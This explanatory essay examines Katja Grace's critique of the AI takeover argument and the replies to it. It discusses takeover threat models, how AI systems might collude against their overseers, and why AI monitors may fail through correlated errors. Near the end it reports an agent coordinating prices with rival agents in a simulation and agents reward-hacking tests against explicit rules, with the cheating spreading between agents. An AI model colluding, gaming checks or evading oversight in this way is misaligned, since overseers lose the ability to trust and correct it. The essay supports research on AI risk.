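# Katja Grace on whether AI's added cognitive labor would overwhelm humanity

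## What did Katja Grace say the argument for AI risk leaves out?

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence poses an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. The usual argument is that AI systems will become smarter than people and end up in charge. In a 2022 blog post, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace, who studies the future effects of AI, listed what she saw as gaps in this argument. One gap is that it includes no estimate of how much cognitive labor AI will add. Cognitive labor here means useful thinking work, whether human brains or machines do it. The amount matters because AI systems can take control of the world only if they do enough of this work toward that end, soon enough.

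Grace co-founded AI Impacts, which works on forecasting questions about AI, and leads its research. She also runs large surveys of AI researchers. TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024) described the survey she released in January 2024, which had over 2,700 respondents, as the largest of its kind.

The post is dated 31 August 2022, and Grace shared it on 14 October on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. AI Impacts (2022) described it as sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument, but Grace presented it more modestly. She was trying out arguments on readers before writing reference pages about AI risk, had not yet reviewed what others had written, and listed whatever had occurred to her. By a "gap" she meant a place in the argument where she did not know what should go. Someone might already have filled it in work she hadn't read, and she might even think it could probably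 be filled.

### The basic case

Grace first wrote out what she called the basic case for AI risk so that she could look for gaps in it. She had pieced it together from reading and from many conversations with people who worry about AI. It has three steps.

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it acts so as to bring about particular outcomes. Goal-directed systems are worth money, training may produce them without anyone intending it, and a system with somewhat inconsistent aims may come under pressure to become more consistent.
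2. The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Nobody has a usable description of human goals, or a procedure for giving a trained system any specific goal. Most goals also supply a reason to grab resources. And a goal can be useful for years before it turns ruinous: an AI that cares only about a company's revenue might serve the company well until it has the means to get revenue by harming everyone else.
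3. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it from humans.

In a footnote, Grace defines "superhuman" as somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is far from godlike. A system is "misaligned" if its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. A "takeover" is the event in step 3, in which AI systems gain control of the future from humans.

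The basic case for AI risk requires only one of two kinds of takeover, rapid or gradual. In a rapid takeover, AI systems destroy humanity using extraordinary skill at designing technology and at strategy. They might already have this skill, or they might gain it through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and capability grows ever faster. In a gradual takeover, AI systems gain power and resources year after year because, being more intelligent, they acquire them more easily than humans do on average.

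In Grace's wording, step 3 is about a set of systems "of a scale likely to occur", but none of the reasons listed under it gives a scale. They are all about how intelligent the systems are or what a slightly better mind might discover.

### From smarter than anyone to stronger than everyone

The first two steps describe AI systems one at a time. The third is about a contest between all the misaligned systems and all of humanity, including its governments, armies, laboratories and the AI tools that still follow instructions. A single machine could beat every living person at every intellectual task and still get less done than a mid-sized university. Even if we know that each machine is smarter than any human, we can't tell who would win without also knowing how many are running, how fast they work and for how long.

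Earlier in the post, Grace disputes the idea that humans owe their power to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of Bob's advantage comes from the intelligence of many other people, who shared and saved what they found. So an AI that outdoes one human does not thereby surpass the shared, accumulated knowledge that makes humans powerful.

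Her best example is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician she calls mythically smart, joined it. She therefore reckons that anyone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to invent even better weapons by itself is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

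Some arithmetic (not hers) shows why quantity matters. If "several years" means three, the project took 300,000 person-years. One AI system with the output of ten staff would need 30,000 years to finish it. A hundred thousand copies of that system, each no more capable than the original, would need under four months, if the work divided perfectly and there were no delays in getting materials such as uranium.

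The headcount makes her point look somewhat stronger than it is. Most of those people built and ran plants rather than doing physics, so the bomb took much less thinking than a hundred thousand people could have done. Counting only scientists and engineers would shrink her factor, though it would still be far above one. It would also make clearer that much of what humans achieve takes physical labor and materials as well as thought, which she mentions only in passing.

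Grace concedes in a footnote that for some feats the total amount of cognitive labor doesn't matter. Suppose that mathematical problems come in levels, and that several people can solve a level 9 problem but nobody can solve a level 10. Humanity as a whole then cannot solve a level 10 either, so the first AI to solve one would surpass all of human society by being slightly better than the best human. The same could be true in one branch of the basic case, where some highly destructive idea lies just out of reach of human minds. A single mind slightly better than ours might find it with a small amount of cognitive labor. The demand for a quantity therefore has much less force against that branch than against the others. One would still have to find out how many dangerous feats are like level 10 problems and how many are like the Manhattan Project.

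### How much, aimed at what, and when

Grace states the general point near the end of the post, under the heading "Quantity of new cognitive labor is an empirical question, not addressed". She says that whether a set of AI systems can take over the world probably depends on how much total cognitive labor they represent. They probably can't if they are in total slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably can, at least in the 21st century, if together they are as capable as a million 21st-century human civilizations.

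Hardly anyone would dispute either extreme. A million civilizations of eight billion people each is 8 × 10¹⁵ people, so even if von Neumann counts as a thousand ordinary thinkers, the two extremes are nearly thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Grace doesn't place a threshold anywhere in that range. She also has no unit of measurement, as she in effect acknowledges when she writes that the systems would be as capable as the civilizations "in some sense". One candidate is the worker-equivalent, the amount of AI work that matches one human worker's output on the same tasks. This unit is usable for office work but awkward for takeover, because there is no human output on that task to match.

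Her second paragraph narrows the total down. It matters how much of the labor is goal-directed at all and highly intelligent, how much of that serves the AI systems' own goals instead of the ones people intended, and how much of *that* goes into taking over the world. Each question takes a fraction of what the one before it left, so the amount that counts is a product:

labor aimed at takeover = total AI labor × share that is goal-directed and highly intelligent × share of that serving the systems' own goals × share of that spent on taking over

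We can call the fraction of AI cognitive labor that serves the systems' own aims, against human wishes, the directed share. If that share is zero, there is no threat of AI takeover, however large the total. But a small share can still be a large amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems do as much thinking as all of humanity, that half of it is goal-directed and highly intelligent, that a hundredth of that half serves the systems' own goals, and that a tenth of that goes into seizing power. The thinking that goes into seizing power is then one part in two thousand of the total, which equals the thinking of four million people.

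In the third paragraph, Grace concedes that if people keep building hardware, AI systems will presumably do most of the world's cognitive labor at some point. She leaves open how long their share will stay small. She argues that a long initial period with only a little advanced AI would probably rule out immediate death for everyone and would improve humanity's chances of controlling a slow-moving power grab. People who write about AI risk call a short transition a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to overwhelming capability within months or less. In a slow takeoff, this takes years or decades. Her claim that a slow start helps is plausible but thinly supported, because the only mechanism she offers is that people would get practice.

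The fourth paragraph sketches how the world might look if this gap matters, and nearly every item on Grace's list ends with such a sketch. In this one, advanced AI brings a lot of new cognitive labor, but only a minuscule fraction of the world's total. Much of it is not goal-directed, and most of it goes to the tasks people intended. Too little goes into scheming to grab much power quickly. AI labor then grows fast and makes up most of the total after several decades, but by then humanity has long experience of dealing with AI systems that try to grab power.

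Grace offers this scenario as one way things could go, not as a forecast. It is less reassuring than it first looks, because the AI systems in it do scheme. Humans are safe at the start because the scheming systems control so little labor, and if humans are still safe at the end, it is because of what they learned in between. The scenario is a fairly complete answer to the worry about rapid destruction, but for the gradual route it offers only a delay and the hope that people use it well.

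Grace's 2022 section does not discuss price, which matters because how much people use something depends on what it costs. A machine that thinks as well as a person for a hundredth of the wage would not remain a minuscule presence for decades unless something held it back. Grace (2026) does consider price in a later essay, *AI*, and expects cognitive labor to become both far more abundant and much cheaper.

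Two other items on the 2022 list are easy to confuse with this one. Under "headroom", Grace doubts that every important task leaves room to do vastly better than humans. In tic-tac-toe, for example, nobody can improve much on good play. Under "speed of intelligence growth", she doubts that AI's contribution to AI research must set off an explosion, since technology has long helped to improve technology without causing one. Someone who rejected both doubts would still need to estimate how much cognitive labor AI would add in total, although very fast growth would make a large total more plausible.

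### A missing premise

Grace shows that takeover does not follow from superhuman ability and bad goals alone. Step 3 would follow with a further premise, such as that AI systems will put more cognitive labor into taking over than humans can withstand, and will do so before humans have learned to control them. The conclusion may still be true, because her post does not show that this premise is false. She estimates none of the quantities in the premise, and critics soon offered reasons to believe it. She objects that the people making the basic case had left it unstated, and that establishing it requires measurements and forecasts rather than reflection on the nature of intelligence.

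She made the same distinction in an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write the newsletter *Future Matters*. They asked about another objection from the post, that a parallel argument would prove corporations to be an existential threat. She answered that the objection showed the case as laid out was not sufficient, but was not a compelling argument for the opposite conclusion. She wanted nearly every part of the case to be more quantitative. She guessed that it fell short of this because people in her circle tend to expect a thing to be either infinitely intense or zero, so when they notice a feedback loop in AI, they expect it to take over the world in seconds.

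In 2024, Grace and two colleagues wrote AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, the reference page that eventually came out of the project. Its list of seven counterarguments and open questions opens with the remark that whether the argument succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one", and the first quantity it mentions is how much badly motivated AI there is. The page's overall verdict is that the argument seems suggestive but not watertight.

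Grace guessed at the end of the 2022 post that "existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern", because enough of the uncertainties might resolve in the dangerous direction. She did not see "how one would come to think it was overwhelmingly likely". When van der Merwe and Stafforini pressed her for a number, she gave 7 percent, which she had reached some time earlier by putting odds on the separate parts of the argument and combining them. She added that, going by her feelings, it should be scarier than that.

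## What did her critics reply?

Few of Grace's critics defended the basic case exactly as she wrote it. They tried to supply its missing premise, mostly by arguing that AI will do enough thinking to overpower humanity whatever happens in the first few years, or that those years will be too short to matter.

### More capable AI, sooner or later

In October 2022 Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, posted a reply that changes one term in the basic case. Grace had written about systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that this leaves the size of the danger unclear, because it depends heavily on how much "somewhat" is. They preferred to say that people will keep building more capable systems, and that at some point these systems will be able to disempower humanity.

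They expect the trend to continue because people want things that are hard to get. Some goals are hard in themselves, such as preventing all disease, and competition makes others harder. Suppose a political party wins an election using a harmless AI that is very good at placing advertisements. If the other party then gets one too, winning will take a better AI. Eventually, they argue, people will want something more difficult than disempowering humanity, and the AI they build for it will be capable of both.

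Grace had already granted that AI will presumably do most of the world's thinking at some point. Her doubts were about the timing, which Jenner and Treutlein explicitly set aside. They asked whether humanity will ever become secure against AI catastrophe, and they admitted that their pessimism rested on fuzzy intuitions rather than quantitative arguments. They also argued from quantity when they said that one reason not to fear corporations in the same way is that a corporation contains relatively few of the world's people.

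In the comments, one reader objected that "at some point" treats the rest of the world as fixed. The reader agreed that some AI could surely take over the world of 2022, but argued that people will get better at controlling AI as they gain experience, so a takeover will require more capable AI. The reader compared AI to soldiers. Spain began its conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and a much smaller modern force could probably conquer the same empire. Extrapolating from this suggests that a single soldier will one day be able to conquer the world, yet no single soldier today can take even a small city. Jenner conceded that the reply had not handled this objection well. He expected AI to improve much faster than people's skill at handling it, and thought a lot would depend on whether people could use some AI systems to check others.

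A second reader pointed out that the risk could shrink fast enough for the total to stay well below certainty, even if humanity never reaches a perfectly secure state. In an invented example, a 2 percent chance of a takeover in every decade adds up to more than 85 percent over a thousand years. If the chance starts at 2 percent and halves each decade, the total for all future time is just under 4 percent. Jenner agreed that this was a weakness in the reply. A slow start could therefore do a great deal of good even if AI never stops improving, provided that people learn from it.

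The same reader thought Jenner and Treutlein had answered the wrong claim. In the reader's view, Grace gave good arguments that things will go fine if takeoff is slow, but Jenner and Treutlein had argued against the idea that AI will never become dangerously capable. Jenner replied that he had found no argument in Grace's post for why a slow takeoff would keep people safe, and he doubted it would help much. He reasoned that people learn by trial and error only when they can see the errors, and they may not see them if an AI deceives its overseers or produces whatever people measure while neglecting what they want.

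Jenner is right that Grace says little about why slowness helps. The one mechanism Grace gives is practice, which depends on weak systems making clumsy attempts to grab power that people notice. If such systems instead behave well until they are strong enough to win, people would mostly learn to trust them during a long slow period. Neither side offered evidence about which is more likely.

### Enough chips already

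Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, addressed the amount of cognitive labor AI would add in a long comment on Grace's post. He thought her objections to step 3 were reasons to expect dangerous AI a bit later, not to expect that it would never come. If groups of humans are more powerful than individuals, he argued, there will sooner or later be groups of AIs too, and he didn't find a society of trillions of them reassuring. He believed the planet already had far more than enough GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, to support AI that could overpower humanity, but he agreed with Grace that whether it does is a relevant empirical question. He thought the danger was serious whether takeoff is fast or slow, and he wasn't confident that slow is safer.

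In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023), some months after the comment, Byrnes estimated how much computing power AGI would need. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI as good at inventing new science as von Neumann was. Byrnes takes his figures for the brain from an earlier report by Joe Carlsmith. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each of them between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Multiplying gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, which Byrnes narrows to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. He allows one FLOP (a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication) per signal, so matching the brain should take at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He suspects that the real requirement is perhaps a hundred times lower, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write that method directly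 instead of simulating nerve cells. He acknowledges that he gives no justification for the factor of a hundred.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card of the time, could do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. Byrnes therefore gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC could run such an AI at human speed.

Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 of these cards. If each could run a mind like von Neumann's, gaming PCs alone could supply about as many minds as the Manhattan Project had staff. However, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for an AI that matches humans, even though they had a less demanding kind of AI in mind. At that rate, one mind would need about 3,600 cards, and all 130,000 would support 36 minds. Byrnes thinks the Metaculus figure is at least 3,000 times too high. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements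 for AGI* thought Byrnes overrated the card, because it reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, whereas the brain's activity is sparse, with most synapses silent at any given moment.

Even if Byrnes is right about the chips, they can't do this work without software that nobody had in 2022. His calculation also assumes that people, or the AI itself, have already spent a few years making that software more efficient. Those years might well be part of the slow start that Grace had in mind.

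The calculation does weaken her case in one respect. Grace imagined that AI's share of the world's thinking would grow as people build hardware, which takes time. If enough hardware is already in place when efficient software appears, AI labor could grow about as quickly as people can install the software. Byrnes calls this a compute overhang. He thinks it is already too late to prevent one by inventing AGI before more chips accumulate.

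### Three hundred million copies

In June 2022, two months before Grace published her post, Holden Karnofsky had estimated how large such a jump might be. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers, without being smarter than humans. Developing a large AI system takes vastly more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will own enough computers to run a great many copies of it.

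Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which uses comparisons with the brain, among other things, to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need. He assumed that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train, and takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run, the same running cost as in Byrnes's calculation. The number of copies follows by division:

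10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computation used for training could thus run about 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's comparisons, that is over a thousand times Google's staff and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer, so it in effect counts as one worker. He also expected the number to grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more machines and find ways to run on less computing power.

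Karnofsky came closer than anyone else in this debate to answering Grace's "how much". But his answer depends entirely on the ratio between the computing power needed to train a human-level AI and the computing power needed to run it, and neither is well known. His figure for running it is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and substituting her figure alone would cut his answer to 30 million. He replies that using her central estimates throughout would raise it. That can only be true if the training figure rose by an even larger factor, in which case human-level AI would arrive later.

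Byrnes noticed a much larger uncertainty. The ratio of training computation to running computation is about seven orders of magnitude lower when estimated from brains instead of language models. As a rough check, a person becomes a skilled adult after about 30 years of running a single brain. If an AI could learn with that little computation, the computation used to train it could run 30 copies for a year, not 300 million. That would not make the AI safe, because it would take little computation to train and its owners could run it on any other machines they could get. The number of copies would then depend on how much hardware the world has and who pays for it.

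The training run also looks very expensive. *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost of 10³⁰ FLOP at about $10 trillion in 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Cotra assumed that no one would spend more than about $100 billion on a training run in 2040. On those figures, the price of computation would have to fall at least a hundredfold before anyone could afford the run.

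The same response argues that a manager at a trading firm who suddenly received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy before getting much out of them. Turning research into products also takes prototypes, clinical trials and regulatory approval, which hundreds of millions of remote workers can't complete by thinking alone. These problems may be temporary, since research might be easy to divide up and stronger AI systems could manage weaker ones. The response still describes Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible, but expresses doubt that it requires so many copies.

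Karnofsky estimated the total amount of AI labor, then asked readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, humans keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow them. He left the question of why the systems might do so for later posts. In Grace's terms, he assumed that 100 percent of AI labor would be directed against humanity. If the share were a tenth of a percent, 300,000 of his 300 million copies would be working against humanity. That is still more than twice the workforce of the Manhattan Project, but far smaller than a rival civilization.

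He also thought that a world much like the one in Grace's slow scenario, where cautious humans give AI only a tiny part of the available computing power, might be even more dangerous. The Cold Takes post quotes Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more machines, until it was running in enormous numbers. From outside, this might look like a trading firm renting servers.

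If that is right, a small AI share is no protection, because it could become a large one without anyone deciding on it. The early steps seem plausible, but the later ones are harder to believe because other people own those computers and are using most of them. An AI that wanted hundreds of millions of copies would have to outbid or steal from much of the world economy, and somebody would probably notice well before it finished.

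### How fast is the loop?

Another writer on LessWrong searched Grace's list for cruxes, points that would change the writer's overall view of the risk if the writer changed their mind about them. The writer concluded that many of the gaps depend on whether there will be an intelligence explosion. In the writer's view, once AI systems think as well as humans and much faster, they will speed up research, including research on AI. Even Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depends on how fast human engineers think. The writer argued that any model of this feedback loop ends in either stagnation or explosion, never in ordinary growth with a small boost, and that if AI does only a small share of the world's thinking, superintelligence has not yet arrived. The writer conceded that a slow takeoff, with many limited AI systems building one another's successors,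 seems less likely to end in existential catastrophe.

The statement about the small share is true by definition if "superintelligence" means whatever the explosion produces. We can't infer from it how long the world stays in that condition. Systems that are superhuman in Grace's modest sense could exist for years while doing very little of the world's thinking.

There is more to the claim that the loop must either stagnate or explode. In a simple model (not the writer's), the level of AI capability *A* improves at a rate that depends on *A* itself:

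d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ

Here *p* measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress, and *k* sets the overall pace. If *p* is below 1, percentage growth gradually slows. If *p* is above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, which in practice means explosive growth until something outside the model stops it. Steady percentage growth requires *p* to be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence, so the writer is right on this point.

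But the explosion can take a long time. With *p* = 2 and a starting level of 1, it arrives after 1/*k* years. If AI begins by improving at 100 percent a year, the explosion comes after one year. At 2 percent, it takes fifty years, and capability rises only tenfold in the first forty-five. Grace had remarked that feedback loops run at very different rates, and in this model *k* sets the rate. The writer doesn't estimate *k*, so the post makes a decent case that a loop exists but assumes that it is fast.

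Even the fifty-year version only partly supports Grace's argument. Almost all of the growth comes in the last five years, so people would have decades of practice with modest AI and very little with the dangerous kind. Whether that practice would help depends on how much people can learn about strong AI systems from weak ones, the same question that divided Jenner and his readers.

Machines may think much faster than brains, which is one reason to expect a fast loop. The LessWrong commenter porby argued that speed alone could be decisive. A mind a hundred times faster than a human does a year of human thinking in under four days. A hundred people could keep up only if they could divide the work neatly, and they can't divide a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. This is a problem for a measure that adds up person-years, because two groups of AI systems with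 the same total could differ greatly in how soon they finish a plan.

But faster thinking does not shorten the wait for a factory or an experiment. If such waiting takes up a tenth of a project's time, thinking a hundred times faster speeds up the whole project about ninefold. If it takes up half, the project speeds up slightly less than twofold. The speedup in AI research therefore depends on how much of that research is thinking, which arguments about the nature of intelligence can't settle.

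The forecasting group AI Futures Project has since estimated when AI will enter a loop of self-improvement. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect much slower progress. The group expects the loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. It bases this on separate forecasts of when the loop will start and how large a jump in capability it will cause. Events can show such forecasts to be wrong, so they are the kind of support Grace asked for. The second forecast matters more for her argument, because a loop that began in two years but took thirty to gather speed would still leave the long slow period she described.

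## How much of the new labor would serve the AI systems' own aims?

Even if a feedback loop made the amount of thinking AI systems do grow explosively, nearly all of that thinking might go into writing software and answering email for the people who run them. Grace's later work is mostly about the purposes AI labor would serve.

In her 2022 post, Grace asked whether AI systems would do enough thinking to take over the world. By June 2023, when she was interviewed for the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she had started comparing the cognitive labor going toward different sets of goals. She was inclined to expect the outcome that more thinking went into bringing about. She meant this as a rough rule, since it ignores every resource except thinking. Under this rule, any thinking that AI does for humans counts against a takeover.

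A lot of AI may serve people's aims, because much of it may consist of tools with no goals of their own. Grace granted that a person with tools is probably less effective than an agent with the same abilities built in, but she wasn't convinced that the agent's advantage is huge. She thought the outcome would depend on how computing power is divided between agents and tools. People could also use some of the tools to keep the agents in check.

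If people run a misaligned AI system only because it does useful work, it may have to spend most of its thinking on that work, even if it hopes to take over the world one day. This is probably Grace's best reason to expect that only a small share of the new labor would serve the systems' own aims. The argument holds only while people control the computers and can tell when a system is slacking. Some assigned work is also useful for a takeover. An AI that runs a company's computer security, for example, learns how to get past that security by doing its job.

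One of the hosts suggested that if AI tools improve in step with the dangerous systems, things might stay fine indefinitely. Grace wouldn't go that far, but she thought a temporary solution could be worth having if people can find another one before it fails. She put the chance that the world would be destroyed at about 19 percent, partly calculated and partly guessed, compared with the 7 percent she had given van der Merwe and Stafforini. She was tempted to go higher because the slow adoption of good masks during COVID had surprised her, and she suspected that she gave too little weight to how people actually behave.

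### A flood of labor and a crowd of new agents

In her April 2026 essay, Grace describes AI as the industrialization of cognitive labor, like the change from gathering wild plants to farming. She expects the new supply to be much less evenly distributed than the old one. Every person is born with one brain's worth of thinking. The head of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much, but even employees keep some of their thinking for themselves and use it to follow politics and look after their own interests. Protecting those interests gets harder if whoever wants to manipulate them can buy vastly more thinking than they have.

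The essay's other subject is what Grace calls "new guys", agents that pursue goals and can act in the world by themselves. Until now, people could make a new agent of any strategic importance only by having a child, so the number of agents changed slowly. Companies will be able to start AI agents very easily, and nobody knows what those agents will value. She expects their numbers to explode because an agent is worth more than a bundle of tools that someone has to operate.

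Grace doubts that any of these changes would be an extinction risk by itself. She thinks the large increase in labor alone would be good, and its unequal distribution would be bad but survivable. The danger is that the changes happen together, so that most of the new labor goes to agents whose values don't favor a long and flourishing human future.

In 2022 she sketched a world in which AI did a minuscule part of the thinking for decades, but she now expects AI to add a huge amount of cognitive labor soon. She is also more confident that people will build agents, though she earlier listed several reasons to doubt that advanced AI would be strongly goal-directed. She had already presented the essay's framework in a 2023 talk. She still gives no figure for the total new labor, the share directed at AI systems' own aims, or the amount that would be enough for a takeover.

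The essay also moves rather quickly from agents doing most of the thinking to agents controlling it. A company's employees do nearly all of its thinking, yet most of that thinking serves the company. Grace made much the same point about misaligned AI in 2023 but leaves it out of the essay. She also doesn't explain in the essay why values that nobody knows would be bad for humans, and relies on the older arguments in the basic case for that step.

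### Half a percent of a very large number

An example with invented numbers shows why the directed share matters so much. Suppose AI systems do 1 percent as much thinking as 8 billion people. Half of this labor is goal-directed, a tenth of that half comes from misaligned systems, and those systems spend a tenth of their effort on their own aims. The directed share is therefore half a percent of the AI labor. The table compares this world with one in which AI does 100 times as much thinking as humanity and the fractions are the same. Each entry is the number of people it would take to do that much thinking.

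| | AI labor is 1% of the human total | AI labor is 100 times the human total |
|---|---|---|
| All AI labor | 80 million | 800 billion |
| Goal-directed | 40 million | 400 billion |
| Goal-directed and misaligned | 4 million | 40 billion |
| Spent on the systems' own aims | 400,000 | 4 billion |

Even in the smaller world, the labor that the AI systems put into their own aims equals the work of about three times the Manhattan Project's workforce. The larger world has ten thousand times as much AI labor as the smaller one. AI labor would grow from the smaller amount to the larger in four years if it increased tenfold each year, or in about thirteen years if it doubled each year.

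How alarming this growth is depends on what kind of task a takeover is. If it is like a research project that takes a fixed amount of thinking, the relevant figure is the total thinking misaligned systems do for their own aims, which has grown ten-thousandfold. If it is a contest, as in Grace's 2023 version, we should compare that total with the thinking humans and AI systems do for other purposes, which is about 20,000 times as large in the smaller world and about 200 times as large in the larger one. Adding still more AI labor hardly changes this ratio, because once AI does nearly all the thinking, the ratio depends only on the share of AI thinking that serves the systems' own aims.

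Other thinking would outweigh the misaligned systems' thinking two hundred to one, but very little of it would go into preventing a takeover. If one person in 100,000 worked on prevention full time, that would be 80,000 people, and the misaligned systems would outnumber them five to one even in the smaller world. Many more people would presumably join them once they noticed the danger, so a lot depends on how long the systems could keep their efforts secret.

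The fractions may well change too. Better training could make misalignment rarer, but the directed share would have to fall from half a percent to one part in two million to keep the last row of the table at 400,000 in the larger world. The share could also jump. If the misaligned systems in the smaller world got their own computers and stopped doing assigned work, the 400,000 would become 4 million without any growth in AI labor.

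Another problem with saying that a tenth of the goal-directed labor is misaligned is that this could describe two different situations. The world might have many kinds of AI agent, a tenth of which have bad goals. Or nearly all the agents might be copies of one model, which has a one-in-ten chance of having bad goals. The average is 400,000 in both cases, but with copies there is a 90 percent chance that the number is zero and a 10 percent chance that it is 4 million, all with the same goals. The second case is probably closer to reality, because a handful of companies make the most capable models.

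### Would the systems act together?

Adding up labor in this way assumes that the workers cooperate. In a crude model where 400,000 people each want something different, each pushes the world one step in a random direction. Most of the pushes cancel out, and the world typically ends up about 630 steps from where it started (the square root of 400,000). If everyone pushes the same way, it moves 400,000 steps. The actual effect is probably somewhere in between, since systems with quite different goals might all want money and computers.

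Ege Erdil, an AI forecasting researcher, thinks AI systems would cooperate far better than people do. In a recorded conversation about Grace's post, he said its big problem was failing to deal with this. He thinks people don't worry much about corporations because corporations are so bad at coordinating, even internally, whereas two AI systems with different goals could replace themselves with a new one that pursues a weighted mixture of both.

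The other speaker objected that large neural networks may understand their own workings no better than humans understand theirs. Neither system could then prove to the other that it would keep the bargain. Erdil agreed that this would defeat the simplest version of the scheme, but suggested that the two systems could still train a successor with mixed goals. The other speaker expected them to have the same trouble people have in giving an AI the goals they want. Erdil thought it might be easier for them, because the successor would go through the same kind of training they did.

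Neither of them had evidence on this last point. If AI systems learn to verify one another's goals, people might be able to use the same methods to check the systems, so progress on Erdil's scheme could help both people and AI systems.

Adam Gleave, the AI safety researcher who compared AI systems to soldiers, agreed in a comment on Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace that AI systems might collude, particularly if they are copies of one another. But he argued that coordination is hard, especially in secret. Many military coups fail because the plotters can't rely on one another, since someone about to break promises to the state may also break promises to fellow plotters. Gleave also thought that people might use some AI systems to keep others in check, and that a system might do better by working for humans in a market economy than by trying to seize power.

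Jenner answered in *All of Erik Jenner's Comments + Replies* that collusion becomes pretty likely at some point, but that things could go badly without it. AI systems might appear to work within the law while humans, who still own the economy on paper, find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. Humanity would then lose control even if no single system could break out and the systems were poor at conspiring. Gleave replied that people already deal with corporations and states that are smarter than they are, and are much better off than in the Stone Age. The objection about coups doesn't apply to Jenner's scenario, because no system in it has to trust a fellow plotter. Assessing the scenario requires evidence about whether people are losing influence over outcomes, rather than whether machines are plotting.

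Some AI agents have already tried to collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, competed with other agents in a simulated business. The model proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". It was pursuing the goal the testers had given it, so the case provides evidence about the ability to collude but little about hidden aims.

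Gleave's hope that AI systems will check one another depends on their having different blind spots. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a monitor from another company may not solve this, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers also choose identical wrong answers more often than chance. This weakens the case for AI monitors, but AI systems could make the same mistakes without conspiring, just as students who learn from the same bad textbook do.

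### Cheating spreads between agents

Researchers can test whether AI systems misbehave independently. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this question with 20,111 AI agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the wrong answer. They also told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it.

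Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. 7 percent of them cheated when working alone. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When that record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

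Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, which left 191 to make their own choices. At the rate of agents working alone, about 13 of those 191 would have cheated. Where the planted honest agents kept quiet, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent, or about 57 agents, three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Some of the rise may have come from seeing honest agents fail, since in a separate experiment seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14 percent.

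Catching the cheats did not prevent more of them. An AI reviewer running on the same model approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is encouraging for Gleave's idea that AI can check AI. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12 percent after three rounds. They were much less effective once the record had marked a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent when the cheat carried no label.

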